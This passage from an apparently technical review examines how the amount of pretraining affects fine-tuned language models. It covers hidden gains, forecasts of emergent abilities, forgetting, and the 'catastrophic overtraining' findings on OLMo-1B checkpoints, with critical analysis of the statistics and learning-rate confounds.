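| 342,000 | 1.4 trillion | 0.4 | 28.6 |
| 424,000 | 1.7 trillion | 1.0 | 29.7 |
| 505,000 | 2.1 trillion | 3.0 | 30.4 |
| 592,000 | 2.4 trillion | 2.7 | 29.7 |
| 738,000 | 3.0 trillion | 2.1 | 26.4 |
| Finished model | 3 trillion | −0.5 | 29.0 |

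Sun and Dredze write that earlier checkpoints gain more from fine-tuning, and also that the gain keeps growing until about step 424,000. For the flat tasks, their figures support only the second statement. The gain more than quadruples between step 1,000 and step 342,000 and then stays about the same. The first statement fits the other group of tasks better. Gains there are small throughout, but slightly larger at the two earliest checkpoints.

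It is also hard to tell where the plateaus begin. The table has no checkpoint between 73 billion and 1.4 trillion tokens, so the gain on flat tasks could have levelled off anywhere in that range. By the conversion above, step 738,000 is at or very near the end of the run, so the last two rows should describe almost the same model, yet their gains differ by 2.6 points in both columns. That difference is larger than the whole spread in flat-task gains between steps 342,000 and 592,000, so a plateau at 424,000 is hard to distinguish from one at 342,000.

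Sun and Dredze suggest that stopping pretraining early may do little harm if fine-tuning follows, although nobody could choose the stopping point from the base model's scores alone. Springer and colleagues later reported that the scores of models instruction-tuned from the same OLMo-1B run eventually fall as pretraining continues.

These results all come from one small model, OLMo-1B, which Sun and Dredze chose partly because it responded to fine-tuning. They first tried another open run, RedPajama-INCITE, but dropped it after finding that fine-tuning improved it only slightly and that its 7-billion-parameter version performed worse than OLMo-1B. They didn't repeat any training with new random seeds or try preference training. OLMo's learning rate falls throughout pretraining, so some of the rising gain could come from the schedule rather than the extra tokens.

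The earlier *Subspace Chronicles* (2023) gives some support for the basic pattern. It tested full fine-tuning on successive checkpoints of a language model. For most tasks, the biggest improvements came between pretraining steps 1,000 and 20,000, and scores on data unlike the fine-tuning examples kept rising slowly after that. Question answering became usable only after step 20,000.

### Predicting when an ability will appear

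If fine-tuning can expose progress that a base model's scores miss, it might also show when those scores are about to rise. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to forecast emergent abilities, where models score at chance until they reach some level of pretraining and then start to improve.

They used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open family of models trained on 1 trillion tokens, in sizes of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Instead of counting tokens, they ordered the checkpoints by pretraining loss $L$, because models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well. They described the score on a task as

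$$S = S_0 + m \cdot \max(E - L,\ 0).$$

The score stays at its floor $S_0$ until the loss falls below $E$, the point of emergence, and then rises with slope $m$. Fine-tuning raised $E$, so less capable checkpoints showed the ability. More fine-tuning data raised $E$ further.

The forecast works by running this backwards. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned six to nine checkpoints of the smallest model, saved between 10 billion and 1 trillion tokens, on many different amounts of data. They fitted the point of emergence as a function of the number of fine-tuning examples $D$:

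$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{a} + C.$$

They then set $D$ to the few examples in an ordinary prompt. This predicts the loss at which a base model will begin to do the task without any fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks: GSM8K, MMLU, CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). The smallest model was at or close to chance on all of them, while the larger two improved before the end of their training, so the forecasts could be checked against actual results. The last column compares the compute used to reach two checkpoints: the first to show the ability, and the most advanced one that the earliest successful forecast needed.

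| Benchmark | Predicted loss at emergence | Actual loss | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 3.9 |
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 4.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.9 |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 2.3 |

Snell and colleagues counted a prediction as successful if it came within 0.1 of the actual loss. That margin is generous because, by their own figures, the losses of Meta's Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters differ by only 0.075, even though the larger one took nearly twice the compute. The errors in the table are smaller, at 0.003 to 0.064.

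The forecasts are also fragile. Leaving out the last checkpoint raised the error on CommonsenseQA from 0.003 to 0.985. Snell and colleagues had drawn two random samples at each data size. Using only one set of samples gave an error of 0.035 on the same benchmark, and using only the other gave 1.557. Someone making a real forecast from one set wouldn't know which of the two they had.

"Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" reports that its method correctly predicted that a second version of OpenLLaMA, trained on different text, would improve on MMLU at a higher loss than the original. Such predictions might help developers choose data without training a large model. The paper also reports fine-tuning Llama 2 models on APPS, a set of hard programming problems that those models almost never solved. The method predicted that a model trained on the same data would start solving them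 at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but there was no such model to check this against.

Snell and colleagues say that checkpoints from one run work as well as models from separate runs. Qi and colleagues found otherwise when they compared checkpoints with models that had finished their learning-rate schedules. Snell and colleagues' forecasts may still be right for other checkpoints, which make up most of the points they were tested on, but finished models could differ slightly.

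In their OpenLLaMA experiments, Snell and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer on MMLU and CommonsenseQA and found a flat stretch followed by a rise. This helps answer one objection to hidden improvement. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that sudden jumps in ability often come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that a smoother measure would show steady progress. If so, the improvement on MNLI might be visible in the base model's probabilities.

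### Stored ability or faster learning

On some tasks, scores stay flat from one pretraining checkpoint to the next but rise once each checkpoint is fine-tuned. Sun and Dredze take this rise as a sign that the later checkpoints already had more ability before fine-tuning, but their experiment doesn't rule out that later checkpoints learn faster from the same examples. Snell and colleagues leave open which explanation is right.

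In additional tests on MMLU, changing the number of examples in the prompt barely moved the point of emergence. Prefix tuning, which trains a short string of artificial input and leaves the model's own weights alone, also had little effect. LoRA, which restricts fine-tuning to simple, low-rank changes in the weights, moved it about as far as full fine-tuning did, even at the most restrictive setting. So the model needed a change to its weights, but a very simple one was enough. This fits better with fine-tuning drawing out an ability the model mostly had already than with teaching it the task from scratch. However, the training data included up to the whole MMLU test set, and a model can learn a good deal from thousands of examples even through a restricted update.

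Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, came close to running a control task that pretraining can't have taught, using 15 checkpoints of Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model. The five fine-tuning datasets included biographies from an invented universe and the genome of a house cat. Barnett trained each model until it stopped improving, on between 10 and 1,100 data points, in 750 runs altogether. The resulting loss followed the formula

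$$L(p, f) = \left(A p^{-\alpha} + G\right) f^{-\beta} + L_{\min},$$

where $p$ is the number of pretraining steps and $f$ is the amount of fine-tuning data. $L_{\min}$ is the loss that no amount of training can remove. $G$, the transfer gap, is what would remain inside the brackets after unlimited pretraining. A large $G$ means that the developer needs more fine-tuning data, since more pretraining won't make up for it.

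The part of the loss above $L_{\min}$ is avoidable in principle. Since $f^{-\beta}$ multiplies everything inside the brackets, the fraction of this avoidable loss that extra pretraining removes is the same for any amount of fine-tuning data. Putting Barnett's fitted values into the formula gives these reductions by the end of Pythia's 300 billion tokens:

| Fine-tuning data | Reduction since 2 billion tokens | Reduction since 21 billion tokens |
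|---|---|---|
| Recent mathematics papers | 89% | 56% |
| Enron company emails | 78% | 42% |
| Statistics textbook | 61% | 24% |
| Invented biographies | 41% | 10% |
| Cat genome | 35% | 8% |

Pretraining removes about a third of the avoidable loss on a cat genome. It should remove almost none if it only stored knowledge about particular subjects, so later checkpoints do seem to be better learners in general. But most of that benefit comes very early, and only 8% is left to gain after 21 billion tokens. For mathematics papers, pretraining after that point still removes more than half of the avoidable loss. Barnett selected papers that appeared after the Pythia training data was collected, so they weren't in it, but plenty of similar text presumably was.

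Faster learning probably doesn't explain everything Sun and Dredze saw. On their flat tasks, the gain from fine-tuning nearly doubled after 73 billion tokens, by which point the general benefit in Barnett's data has mostly run out. But this comparison is between two different models and relies on a fitted curve. Barnett also measured loss rather than correct answers and didn't track base scores, so the Pythia results can't show hidden improvement directly.

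Another Pythia experiment points towards a general benefit that lasts longer. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) trained models to give the next step of a logical proof without writing out any reasoning. The proofs use made-up properties such as "zorbi", so the model can't have memorised them. Difficulty depends on the lookahead, which is roughly how many steps ahead the model must search to avoid a dead end. Training starts with easy problems and moves to a harder set each time the model gets 98% of recent ones right.

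With the same fine-tuning compute, the fully pretrained 1.4-billion-parameter model reached a lookahead of 63, while a model that started from random weights reached 23. Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned checkpoints from steps 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 (about 2, 21 and 210 billion tokens), and the later ones advanced faster. However, the problems are written in English, with rules such as "if Alice is a cat, then Alice is a mammal", so a later checkpoint may advance faster because it processes such sentences better, rather than because it learns new things faster.

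### Prompt wording

The amount of pretraining also affects how well a fine-tuned model handles unfamiliar prompt wording. Sun and Dredze fine-tuned their checkpoints on one prompt format, in which short labels mark the inputs and the place for the answer. They then tested the models with the same format, with the text without labels, and with an ordinary request such as "Provide a summary".

Models fine-tuned from early checkpoints did much better when the test used the same format as fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned from later checkpoints depended gradually less on that format, and could also do the task when the prompt phrased it as an instruction. Sun and Dredze infer that fine-tuning partly teaches a model the format of a task, and that more pretraining makes the fine-tuned model less sensitive to that format.

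An assistant needs this flexibility because its users won't phrase their requests like its training data. But these tests covered only recognising a familiar task in new words, which is much easier than following an instruction to do something new. Dependence on format can also distort the fine-tuned curve, as it does the base curve. If the test layout differs from the training layout, later pretraining will appear to have added more skill than it did.

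### Abilities lost in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on one task often lowered scores on others. When Sun and Dredze fine-tuned checkpoints to classify text, the checkpoints' scores on writing tasks fell by 61.4% on average compared with the base models. Fine-tuning on writing tasks changed classification scores by 0.3%, which isn't significantly different from zero.

The second result is weaker evidence than it seems. As Sun and Dredze point out, the base models were already guessing on the classification tasks, so their scores could not fall much. The scoring method also limited any drop, because it chose whichever permitted label the model gave the highest probability. When the finished base model wrote its own answers to MNLI questions, it scored zero.

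Fine-tuning could hurt performance even on closely related tasks. Training on MNLI improved scores on other datasets about how sentences relate, but training on PAWS lowered scores on other paraphrase datasets. On one of these, STS-B, the finished model's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 74.4%.

Sun and Dredze repeated the transfer tests on Llama 3 8B and found almost the same loss on writing tasks, 61.0%, so this kind of forgetting isn't limited to OLMo-1B. But they had only the final Llama checkpoint, so they couldn't test whether a larger model forgets more or less as its pretraining gets longer.

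## When more pretraining gives a worse fine-tuned model

Sun and Dredze suggested that developers who plan to fine-tune could stop pretraining early without losing much. Springer and colleagues studied the same OLMo-1B run and found that the model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was a better base model than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but did worse after instruction tuning.

They define catastrophic overtraining as any case where pretraining beyond a certain number of tokens lowers a model's performance after a later modification. Fine-tuning is the main example, but compressing the model or adding random noise to its weights would also count. The inflection point is the number of tokens at which performance begins to fall. For checkpoints saved at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots$, it is the smallest $t_i$ for which

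$$P(t_{i+1}) < P(t_i).$$

Since $P$ depends on the recipe and the test, one pretraining run can have many inflection points, or none. Taken literally, the definition also includes a dip caused by noise between two neighbouring checkpoints.

Testing for catastrophic overtraining means comparing two fine-tuned models that had different amounts of pretraining. Forgetting is measured in a single model, before and after fine-tuning, so a recipe could cause heavy forgetting at every checkpoint and still produce its best model from the last one.

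### Models, recipes and tests

Springer and colleagues took six checkpoints from each of three open runs.

| Run | Checkpoints, in trillions of tokens | Tokens per parameter at the last one |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 0.04, 0.5, 1.5, 1.9, 2.4, 3.1 | About 3,100 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.08, 0.5, 1.9, 2.5, 3.1, 3.9 | About 560 |
| Amber | 0.12, 0.31, 0.75, 0.94, 1.1, 1.3 | About 190 |

(The OLMo-1B checkpoint listed at 2.4 trillion had seen 2.353 trillion tokens, and is the one they call the 2.3-trillion checkpoint.)

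Springer and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint in three ways. The first was SFT on the 180,000 preferred answers in Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations that each have two possible answers, one of which a person preferred. Developers normally use this dataset for preference training. The second was SFT on 200,000 examples drawn at random from TÜLU. The third was LLaVA, which turns a language model into one that can also answer questions about images. It first trains an adapter between a vision model and the language model, then fine-tunes the whole language model on instructions that come with images.

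The target-task score for instruction tuning was AlpacaEval, in which a judge, here Llama 3 70B Instruct, compares two models' answers to the same instruction. AlpacaEval's usual opponent is GPT-4, which would have beaten these small models almost every time, so Springer and colleagues instead used a model of the same architecture fine-tuned on the same data. A score of 50% therefore means doing as well as that opponent, and scores for different runs or datasets aren't comparable. For image tuning, the target score was an average over five vision benchmarks. The general scores came from standard tests such as ARC (school science questions), HellaSwag, PIQA (physical common sense) and Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), with five solved examples in each prompt.

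For every checkpoint, they tried seven learning rates between $10^{-6}$ and $2 \times 10^{-4}$, or five in the case of image tuning, and kept the one with the best target-task score. They then measured the general scores of that same model:

$$\eta^{*}(t) = \arg\max_{\eta}\, S_{\text{target}}\bigl(R_\eta(\theta_t)\bigr), \qquad P_{\text{general}}(t) = S_{\text{general}}\bigl(R_{\eta^{*}(t)}(\theta_t)\bigr).$$

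The target-task curve shows the best each checkpoint could do with this recipe, but the general curve doesn't. A smaller learning rate might have preserved more of a checkpoint's general ability, with a slightly lower target score.

### The fall in OLMo-1B

OLMo-1B's base scores rose throughout pretraining on all the tests. After tuning on Anthropic-HH, however, the last checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the 2.4-trillion-token checkpoint, and 2% lower on ARC. HellaSwag and PIQA scores also fell. Overall, the last checkpoint performed about as well as the one at 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of pretraining brought no net benefit with this recipe. Springer and colleagues also report falls in both AlpacaEval and the general scores with TÜLU as the tuning data.

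Image tuning gave more mixed results. The target-task score kept rising up to the last checkpoint, while the PIQA score fell. On ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande, Springer and colleagues describe a widening gap between the base model and the fine-tuned one, which is a much weaker finding than a fall. If the base score rises by 3 points and the fine-tuned score by 1, the gap widens by 2, but the later checkpoint still makes the better fine-tuned model. A developer has a reason to prefer the earlier checkpoint only if the fine-tuned score itself falls. Even the fall on PIQA is a weak reason, because someone who wants a model that understands images would probably accept a small loss on PIQA.

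Springer and colleagues say that for both kinds of tuning, scores start to fall beyond 2.5 trillion pretraining tokens. They had no checkpoint between 2.35 and 3.09 trillion, so the last checkpoint is the only evidence of a decline, and the peak could be anywhere from 1.9 to 3.1 trillion. Testing a few more checkpoints in that gap would show whether scores decline steadily or the last checkpoint is unusual. The OLMo developers published hundreds of checkpoints, so this would require only the extra fine-tuning.

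### The size of the fall compared with the noise

Each score is an average over three fine-tuning runs. Springer and colleagues show the individual benchmarks and their error bars as graphs, without a table of values, but it is easy to work out how steady the runs would have to be. If repeated runs from the same checkpoint have a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of

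$$s\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 0.82\,s.$$

With so few runs, a difference has to reach about $2.3\,s$ to be significant at the usual 5% level. A fall of 2 points would be significant if $s$ were below about 0.9 points, and a fall of 3 points if $s$ were below about 1.3. Those values are plausible for fine-tuning, but they leave little room for more variation between runs. It is also unclear from the text whether "3%" means 3 points or 3% of the score. If it means 3% of a score near 50%, the fall is only 1.5 points.

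The choice of test questions adds noise too. The harder half of ARC has 1,172 test questions, so a single score of around 35% has a standard error of 1.4 points. AlpacaEval's standard set of 805 instructions would give an error of about 1.8 points at a score of 50%. Springer and colleagues report using 20,000 instructions, which would reduce the error to 0.4 points.

A drop on several benchmarks at once is more convincing than a drop on one. But all of a checkpoint's general scores come from the same few fine-tuned models, so a problem with those models will lower several scores together.

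The choice of learning rate could do that. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models on Anthropic-HH at a range of learning rates. At the same loss on the fine-tuning data, models trained with higher rates had lost more of their general ability. So if two rates give nearly the same AlpacaEval score, a little noise can determine which one Springer and colleagues' procedure selects, and the general scores will depend on which rate that is. The invented numbers below show how this could produce a fall.

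| Checkpoint | Learning rate | AlpacaEval | General score | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 trillion | $10^{-5}$ | 52.1 | 60 | Yes |
| 2.4 trillion | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 51.9 | 57 | No |
| 3.1 trillion | $10^{-5}$ | 51.9 | 60 | No |
| 3.1 trillion | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 52.1 | 57 | Yes |

The reported general score would drop from 60 to 57 even though the two checkpoints respond identically to each rate. Comparing the checkpoints at one fixed rate would reveal this, and Springer and colleagues include graphs for every rate as well as for the selected ones.

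This can't explain the fall on AlpacaEval itself. The reported score is the best from seven rates, so a fall means that none of them brought the last checkpoint up to the earlier one's best. That makes AlpacaEval the better evidence for a reversal, but Springer and colleagues chose the rate and reported the result on the same test, which inflates every score a little. The best rate for the last checkpoint might also lie between two of the rates they tried, since they tried none between $10^{-5}$ and $5 \times 10^{-5}$.

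### Comparison with the earlier study of the same run

Sun and Dredze fine-tuned checkpoints from the same run and reported a plateau after about 1.8 trillion tokens, with no later decline. Both studies include the checkpoint at step 738,000, which is the last in Springer and colleagues' series and the last numbered one in Sun and Dredze's.

| | Springer and colleagues | Sun and Dredze |
|---|---|---|
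| Checkpoints after 1 trillion tokens | 4 | 6 |
| Instruction data | Anthropic-HH, or part of TÜLU | A later version of TÜLU |
| Learning rate for instruction tuning | Best of seven, $10^{-6}$ to $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Examples per training step | 256 | 8 |
| Fine-tuning runs per checkpoint | 3 | 1 |
| Main result | AlpacaEval and individual benchmarks | Average gain over groups of tasks |

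The recipe alone probably doesn't account for the different conclusions, because Springer and colleagues report a reversal with TÜLU as well as Anthropic-HH.

The learning rate is a more plausible explanation, but still an uncertain one. Sun and Dredze used a rate near the bottom of Springer and colleagues' range, and lower rates generally do less damage. However, each of their steps used 8 examples instead of 256, so they took 32 times as many steps to get through the same amount of data, and they made five passes through it. Those small steps could have changed the weights as much as fewer large ones, and neither study reports how far the weights of OLMo-1B moved.

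I think the way the results were summarised explains most of the disagreement.

Sun and Dredze's own figures show something like a fall in the gain from fine-tuning. By their account, base scores on both groups of tasks had levelled off by step 342,000, so any later change in the gain should come from the fine-tuned score. The table compares the average gain at steps 505,000 and 592,000 (2.1 and 2.5 trillion tokens) with the average for step 738,000 and the finished model, which are nearly the same model.

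| Group of tasks | Average gain, 2.1 and 2.5 trillion tokens | Average gain, last two models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that improve in pretraining | 2.9 | 0.8 | −2.1 |
| Tasks that stay flat | 30.1 | 27.7 | −2.4 |

Both groups lose about 2 points, about as much as the fall on ARC in the later study. This is weak evidence for a reversal, because the last two models differ by 2.6 points in each group, and Sun and Dredze measured uncertainty only by resampling the test results. Still, their data can't rule out a fall as large as the one Springer and colleagues found. Using one fine-tuning run per checkpoint can easily hide or create an effect this small.

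### The learning rate during pretraining

The public checkpoints also differ in learning rate, as Springer and colleagues acknowledge. In OLMo-1B, the rate fell by more than half between the 2.4-trillion-token checkpoint and the final one, so the experiment can't show whether the extra tokens or the lower rate made the final checkpoint worse.

To remove this difference, they pretrained much smaller models from scratch, each to the end of its own schedule, and found that some of these also got worse with more pretraining. Rofin and colleagues nevertheless attribute the decline to learning rate decay, and *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports better fine-tuned models when pretraining is done without it.

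### Later studies

In the closest thing to a replication, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025, *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*) fine-tuned intermediate checkpoints on Anthropic-HH with five random seeds. Models tuned from late checkpoints won about half of their comparisons with the model tuned from the final checkpoint, so the extra pretraining neither clearly helped nor clearly hurt. The loss on data unlike the fine-tuning examples was flat or slightly higher. These results look more like a plateau than a reversal, and fit Sun and Dredze's conclusion better than Springer and colleagues'.

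*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found a reversal in MultiBERT, a family of small models that learn to fill in missing words instead of continuing a text. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint from step 2,000,000 had worse test accuracy than those from steps 20,000 and 200,000, despite a lower cross-entropy loss. These checkpoints span a hundredfold range of pretraining, so the evidence for a reversal isn't limited to a single late dip in OLMo-1B.

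The same study also tested the stability of fine-tuning OLMo checkpoints on GSM8K. It slightly disturbed one copy of a model during fine-tuning and checked whether that copy ended up in a different part of the loss landscape from an undisturbed copy. Longer pretraining could make the copies drift further apart. This fits the idea that later checkpoints are more easily disturbed, but a less stable model isn't necessarily worse.

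In Rofin and colleagues' experiment, OLMo, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3 all lost general ability during fine-tuning. This confirms that fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH causes forgetting in a range of models, not only in the original OLMo-1B. But comparing learning rates on one base model doesn't show whether an earlier checkpoint would have produced a better fine-tuned model, so these results alone don't replicate catastrophic overtraining.

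In the completed models of Qi and colleagues, only scores on tasks outside the recipe fell, and only slightly.

### Models with 7 billion parameters or more

Springer and colleagues called catastrophic overtraining "both fundamental and universal" in an early workshop abstract, but left that phrase out of the conference version's abstract. Their results for larger models are a good reason for caution about that claim. In the preprint, they state that 7-billion-parameter OLMo models showed no catastrophic overtraining up to 3 trillion tokens under the same fine-tuning and tests. They dropped that statement from the main text of the conference version but kept the graphs.

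This null result rules out the simplest rule, that any model starts to get worse at around 2.5 trillion tokens. It is much weaker evidence against a rule based on tokens per parameter. OLMo-1B did best at about 2,350 tokens per parameter, while OLMo-2-7B had about 440 at 3.1 trillion tokens and 560 at its last checkpoint. OLMo-1B passed both of those ratios in the first fifth of its run. A 7-billion-parameter model would need about 16 trillion tokens to reach OLMo-1B's best ratio, and Amber stopped at 1.3 trillion.

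Some newer open runs come closer. The smaller Apertus model, with 8 billion parameters, was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter. SmolLM3 has only 3 billion parameters, but it is still larger than OLMo-1B. Fine-tuning late checkpoints from its long first stage would test for a reversal at that size without a falling learning rate complicating the result.

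## Why later checkpoints are damaged more by the same change

Fine-tuning teaches a model by changing its weights, which usually damages some of its existing abilities. Springer and colleagues explain the reversal in OLMo-1B by proposing that a change of a given size does more damage the more pretraining a model has had. They call this progressive sensitivity. A later checkpoint starts with more ability but also loses more, and after enough pretraining the added loss may outweigh the added ability.

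The public checkpoints differ in learning rate. To test this without that difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters on 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 billion tokens of web text. Each combination of model size and token count had its own run, with a cosine schedule that lowered the learning rate to zero. Most of the results they present are for the 30-million-parameter model, whose runs cover about 130 to 4,300 tokens per parameter. The longest run is more overtrained than OLMo-1B.

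Models this small do badly on benchmarks, so the experiments measure loss instead. The loss on held-out web text shows how much general ability survives a change, and the loss on held-out fine-tuning data shows how well the model learned the target task. Lower is better for both, so a reversal appears as a rise. (Springer and colleagues label their graphs as perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. But they mention values below 6, which are far too low for the perplexity of such small models, so the graphs almost certainly show the loss itself.)

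### Adding random noise

The simplest change is to add a random number to every weight:

$$\tilde\theta = \theta + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \gamma^2 \Sigma).$$

Here $\Sigma$ contains the variances of the weights before training, so layers that started with larger weights get more noise. The factor $\gamma$ sets the overall size of the noise, and Springer and colleagues varied it from 0.0025 to 0.04. For any fixed $\gamma$, models from every token budget get noise of the same size.

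At each noise level, the damage increased with the number of pretraining tokens. The loss after adding noise is the sum of the base loss and this damage:

$$L_{\text{noisy}}(t) = L_{\text{base}}(t) + D(t).$$

Early in pretraining, the base loss falls faster than the damage rises, so their sum falls. But each doubling of the pretraining tokens improves the base model less than the one before, while the damage keeps growing. Eventually the damage rises faster than the base loss falls, so the sum starts to rise. The result is the U-shaped curve that Springer and colleagues found, with the inflection point at the bottom.

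The invented numbers below illustrate why larger changes make the inflection point come earlier. The large change is twice the size of the small one and does four times the damage, because damage grows roughly with the square of the size when changes are small.

| Tokens | Base loss | Damage, small change | Total | Damage, large change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 billion | 3.80 | 0.02 | 3.82 | 0.08 | 3.88 |
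| 32 billion | 3.70 | 0.04 | 3.74 | 0.16 | 3.86 |
| 64 billion | 3.64 | 0.07 | 3.71 | 0.28 | 3.92 |
| 128 billion | 3.60 | 0.12 | 3.72 | 0.48 | 4.08 |

With the small change, the total loss is lowest at 64 billion tokens, but with the large change, after 32 billion tokens the damage grows faster than the base loss falls. A change much smaller than either might not make the total loss rise within 128 billion tokens, even though the damage would still be increasing. Progressive sensitivity can therefore occur in a run without catastrophic overtraining.

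The weights can grow or shrink during pretraining, which changes how large noise of a fixed size is relative to them. This could explain part of the trend.

The noise experiments also help rule out one explanation for the reversal. A network of fixed size has limited capacity, so a model that fits its pretraining data very closely might have to lose more of what it learned to make room for something new. Rofin and colleagues argue that capacity can't be the whole story, because the learning rate used in fine-tuning also affects forgetting. Noise is another reason to doubt the explanation, since it teaches the model nothing and so takes up no capacity.

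Quantisation, a more practical change of the same kind, stores each weight with fewer bits. This makes the model cheaper to run but rounds its weights slightly. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) reports that the damage from quantisation grew with the amount of training data at every model size tested, and that for the same amount of data, the damage was smaller in larger models. Past some point, more pretraining made the quantised model worse. The paper suggests that longer training packs more information into the weights, so disturbing them destroys more. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in models with 60 million parameters, pretrained on 12 to 192 billion tokens.

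Springer and colleagues' small models don't completely isolate the effect of extra tokens. Every run ends at a learning rate of zero, but a 128-billion-token run spends 32 times as many steps at low learning rates as a 4-billion-token run. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) shows that this difference could matter. With cosine schedules, damage from quantisation grew as models were trained on more tokens. With warmup-stable-decay schedules, it grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and didn't grow at all in a 160-million-parameter one.

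### Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate

Unlike random noise, fine-tuning pushes the weights in directions that help with a task. To see whether later models are also more sensitive to these changes, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ten datasets. Eight were classification or multiple-choice tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review, and the other two were text from GSM8K and Python code. They tried 27 learning rates, from $4 \times 10^{-6}$ to $6 \times 10^{-3}$, with up to four passes through the data.

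The first comparison was between models fine-tuned at the same learning rate, which was meant to make the changes roughly equal in size. As a check, the distance between the weights before and after fine-tuning was measured. It was approximately proportional to the learning rate and didn't depend on how long the model had been pretrained. So if later checkpoints are damaged more at the same learning rate, it isn't because their weights move further.

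On all ten datasets, fine-tuning raised the web-text loss more the longer the model had been pretrained. At high enough learning rates, this increase outgrew the improvement in the base model, so the loss after fine-tuning followed the same U-shaped curve as it had with noise. The inflection point came earlier at higher rates. In some cases, the loss on the fine-tuning task itself also began to rise with more pretraining.

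Springer and colleagues excluded from their graphs any learning rate at which the web-text loss reached 6 for any token budget, since a model in that state has lost most of its ability. The reversals in the graphs therefore come from fine-tuning that left the models reasonably intact.

A low learning rate does less damage to general ability, but the model may also learn less of the target task. Up to a point, higher rates gave a better loss on that task, so the rate that best protects general ability usually isn't the best one for learning the task.

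### Choosing the best learning rate

The best learning rate for the target task may change as pretraining gets longer, so retuning it for each model could prevent a reversal. Springer and colleagues distinguish three cases:

| Best learning rate as pretraining grows | Target-task score | General score |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | Eventually falls | Eventually falls |
| Falls slowly | Can keep rising | Eventually falls |
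| Falls quickly | Keeps rising | Keeps rising |

If the best learning rate stays constant across checkpoints, tuning it doesn't help, because every checkpoint is trained at the same rate and later ones are more sensitive. If the best rate falls slowly, post-training changes later checkpoints less, which may be enough for the target-task score to keep improving but not enough to protect general ability. If it falls quickly, the smaller changes offset the greater sensitivity, and extra pretraining improves both scores.

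A rough calculation gives an idea of how fast the rate would have to fall. For small changes, damage grows with the square of the distance that the weights move, and that distance is about proportional to the learning rate $\eta$. So

$$D(t) \approx c(t)\,\eta^2,$$

where $c(t)$ is the sensitivity after $t$ tokens. If the sensitivity quadruples, halving the learning rate keeps the damage the same. The rate can fall a little more slowly than this without causing a reversal, since the base model is improving at the same time. Whether the best rate actually falls that fast depends on the task. A later checkpoint that can nearly do the task already may need only a small change, but one that has to learn something unfamiliar may still need a large one.

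Springer and colleagues show results for six datasets, using the best rate for each model and averaging over three fine-tuning runs. In the table, "worse" means that the loss eventually rose with more pretraining.

| Dataset | Task | Target-task loss | Web-text loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Mathematics text | Not worse | Worse |
| StarCoder-Python | Python code | Not worse | Worse |
| SocialIQa | Questions about social situations | Not worse | Not worse |
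| MR | Sentiment of film reviews | Not worse | Worse |
| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | Worse | Worse |
| TREC | Sorting questions by type | Worse | Not worse |

After the learning rate was tuned, the reversal in general ability remained on four of the six datasets, and the reversal on the target task remained on two. Three datasets match the pattern for a slowly falling learning rate, RTE matches the pattern for a constant one, and SocialIQa matches the pattern for a quickly falling one. TREC matches none of these patterns because its target-task loss got worse but its web-text loss didn't.

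The evidence on target tasks is weaker than the evidence on general ability. It comes from two classification datasets, one of which, RTE, has only about 2,500 training examples, so a model with 30 million parameters may barely learn the task. Small changes in a loss close to that of random guessing would be weak evidence about larger models.

As with OLMo-1B, choosing the learning rate by the target task alone may leave general ability worse than it needs to be, and Springer and colleagues note that a lower rate can delay the inflection point. Watts and colleagues made a fairer comparison by setting a target fine-tuning loss for each 60-million-parameter model and picking, from the runs that reached it, the one that raised the web-text loss least. With standard pretraining, the models still got worse beyond a certain point on Python code, mathematics questions and text about music. The reversal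 is therefore unlikely to come only from choosing the wrong learning rate.

### A network that learns one feature at a time

Springer and colleagues also study progressive sensitivity in a network simple enough to analyse exactly. It receives a list of $d$ numbers, $x$, and learns to output $y = Ax$, where $A$ is a fixed matrix. The network has two layers, so its output is $W_1 W_2 x$. Since it has no other operations, the two layers can compute only what a single layer could, but they learn differently.

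Any such matrix can be split into $d$ independent features. Each one picks out a direction in the input, multiplies it by a strength $s_i$ and sends the result in some direction in the output. Number the features from strongest to weakest, so that $s_1 > s_2 > \dots > s_d > 0$. If the inputs are standard Gaussian noise and the network has learned feature $i$ with strength $u_i$, its loss is

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{d} (u_i - s_i)^2.$$

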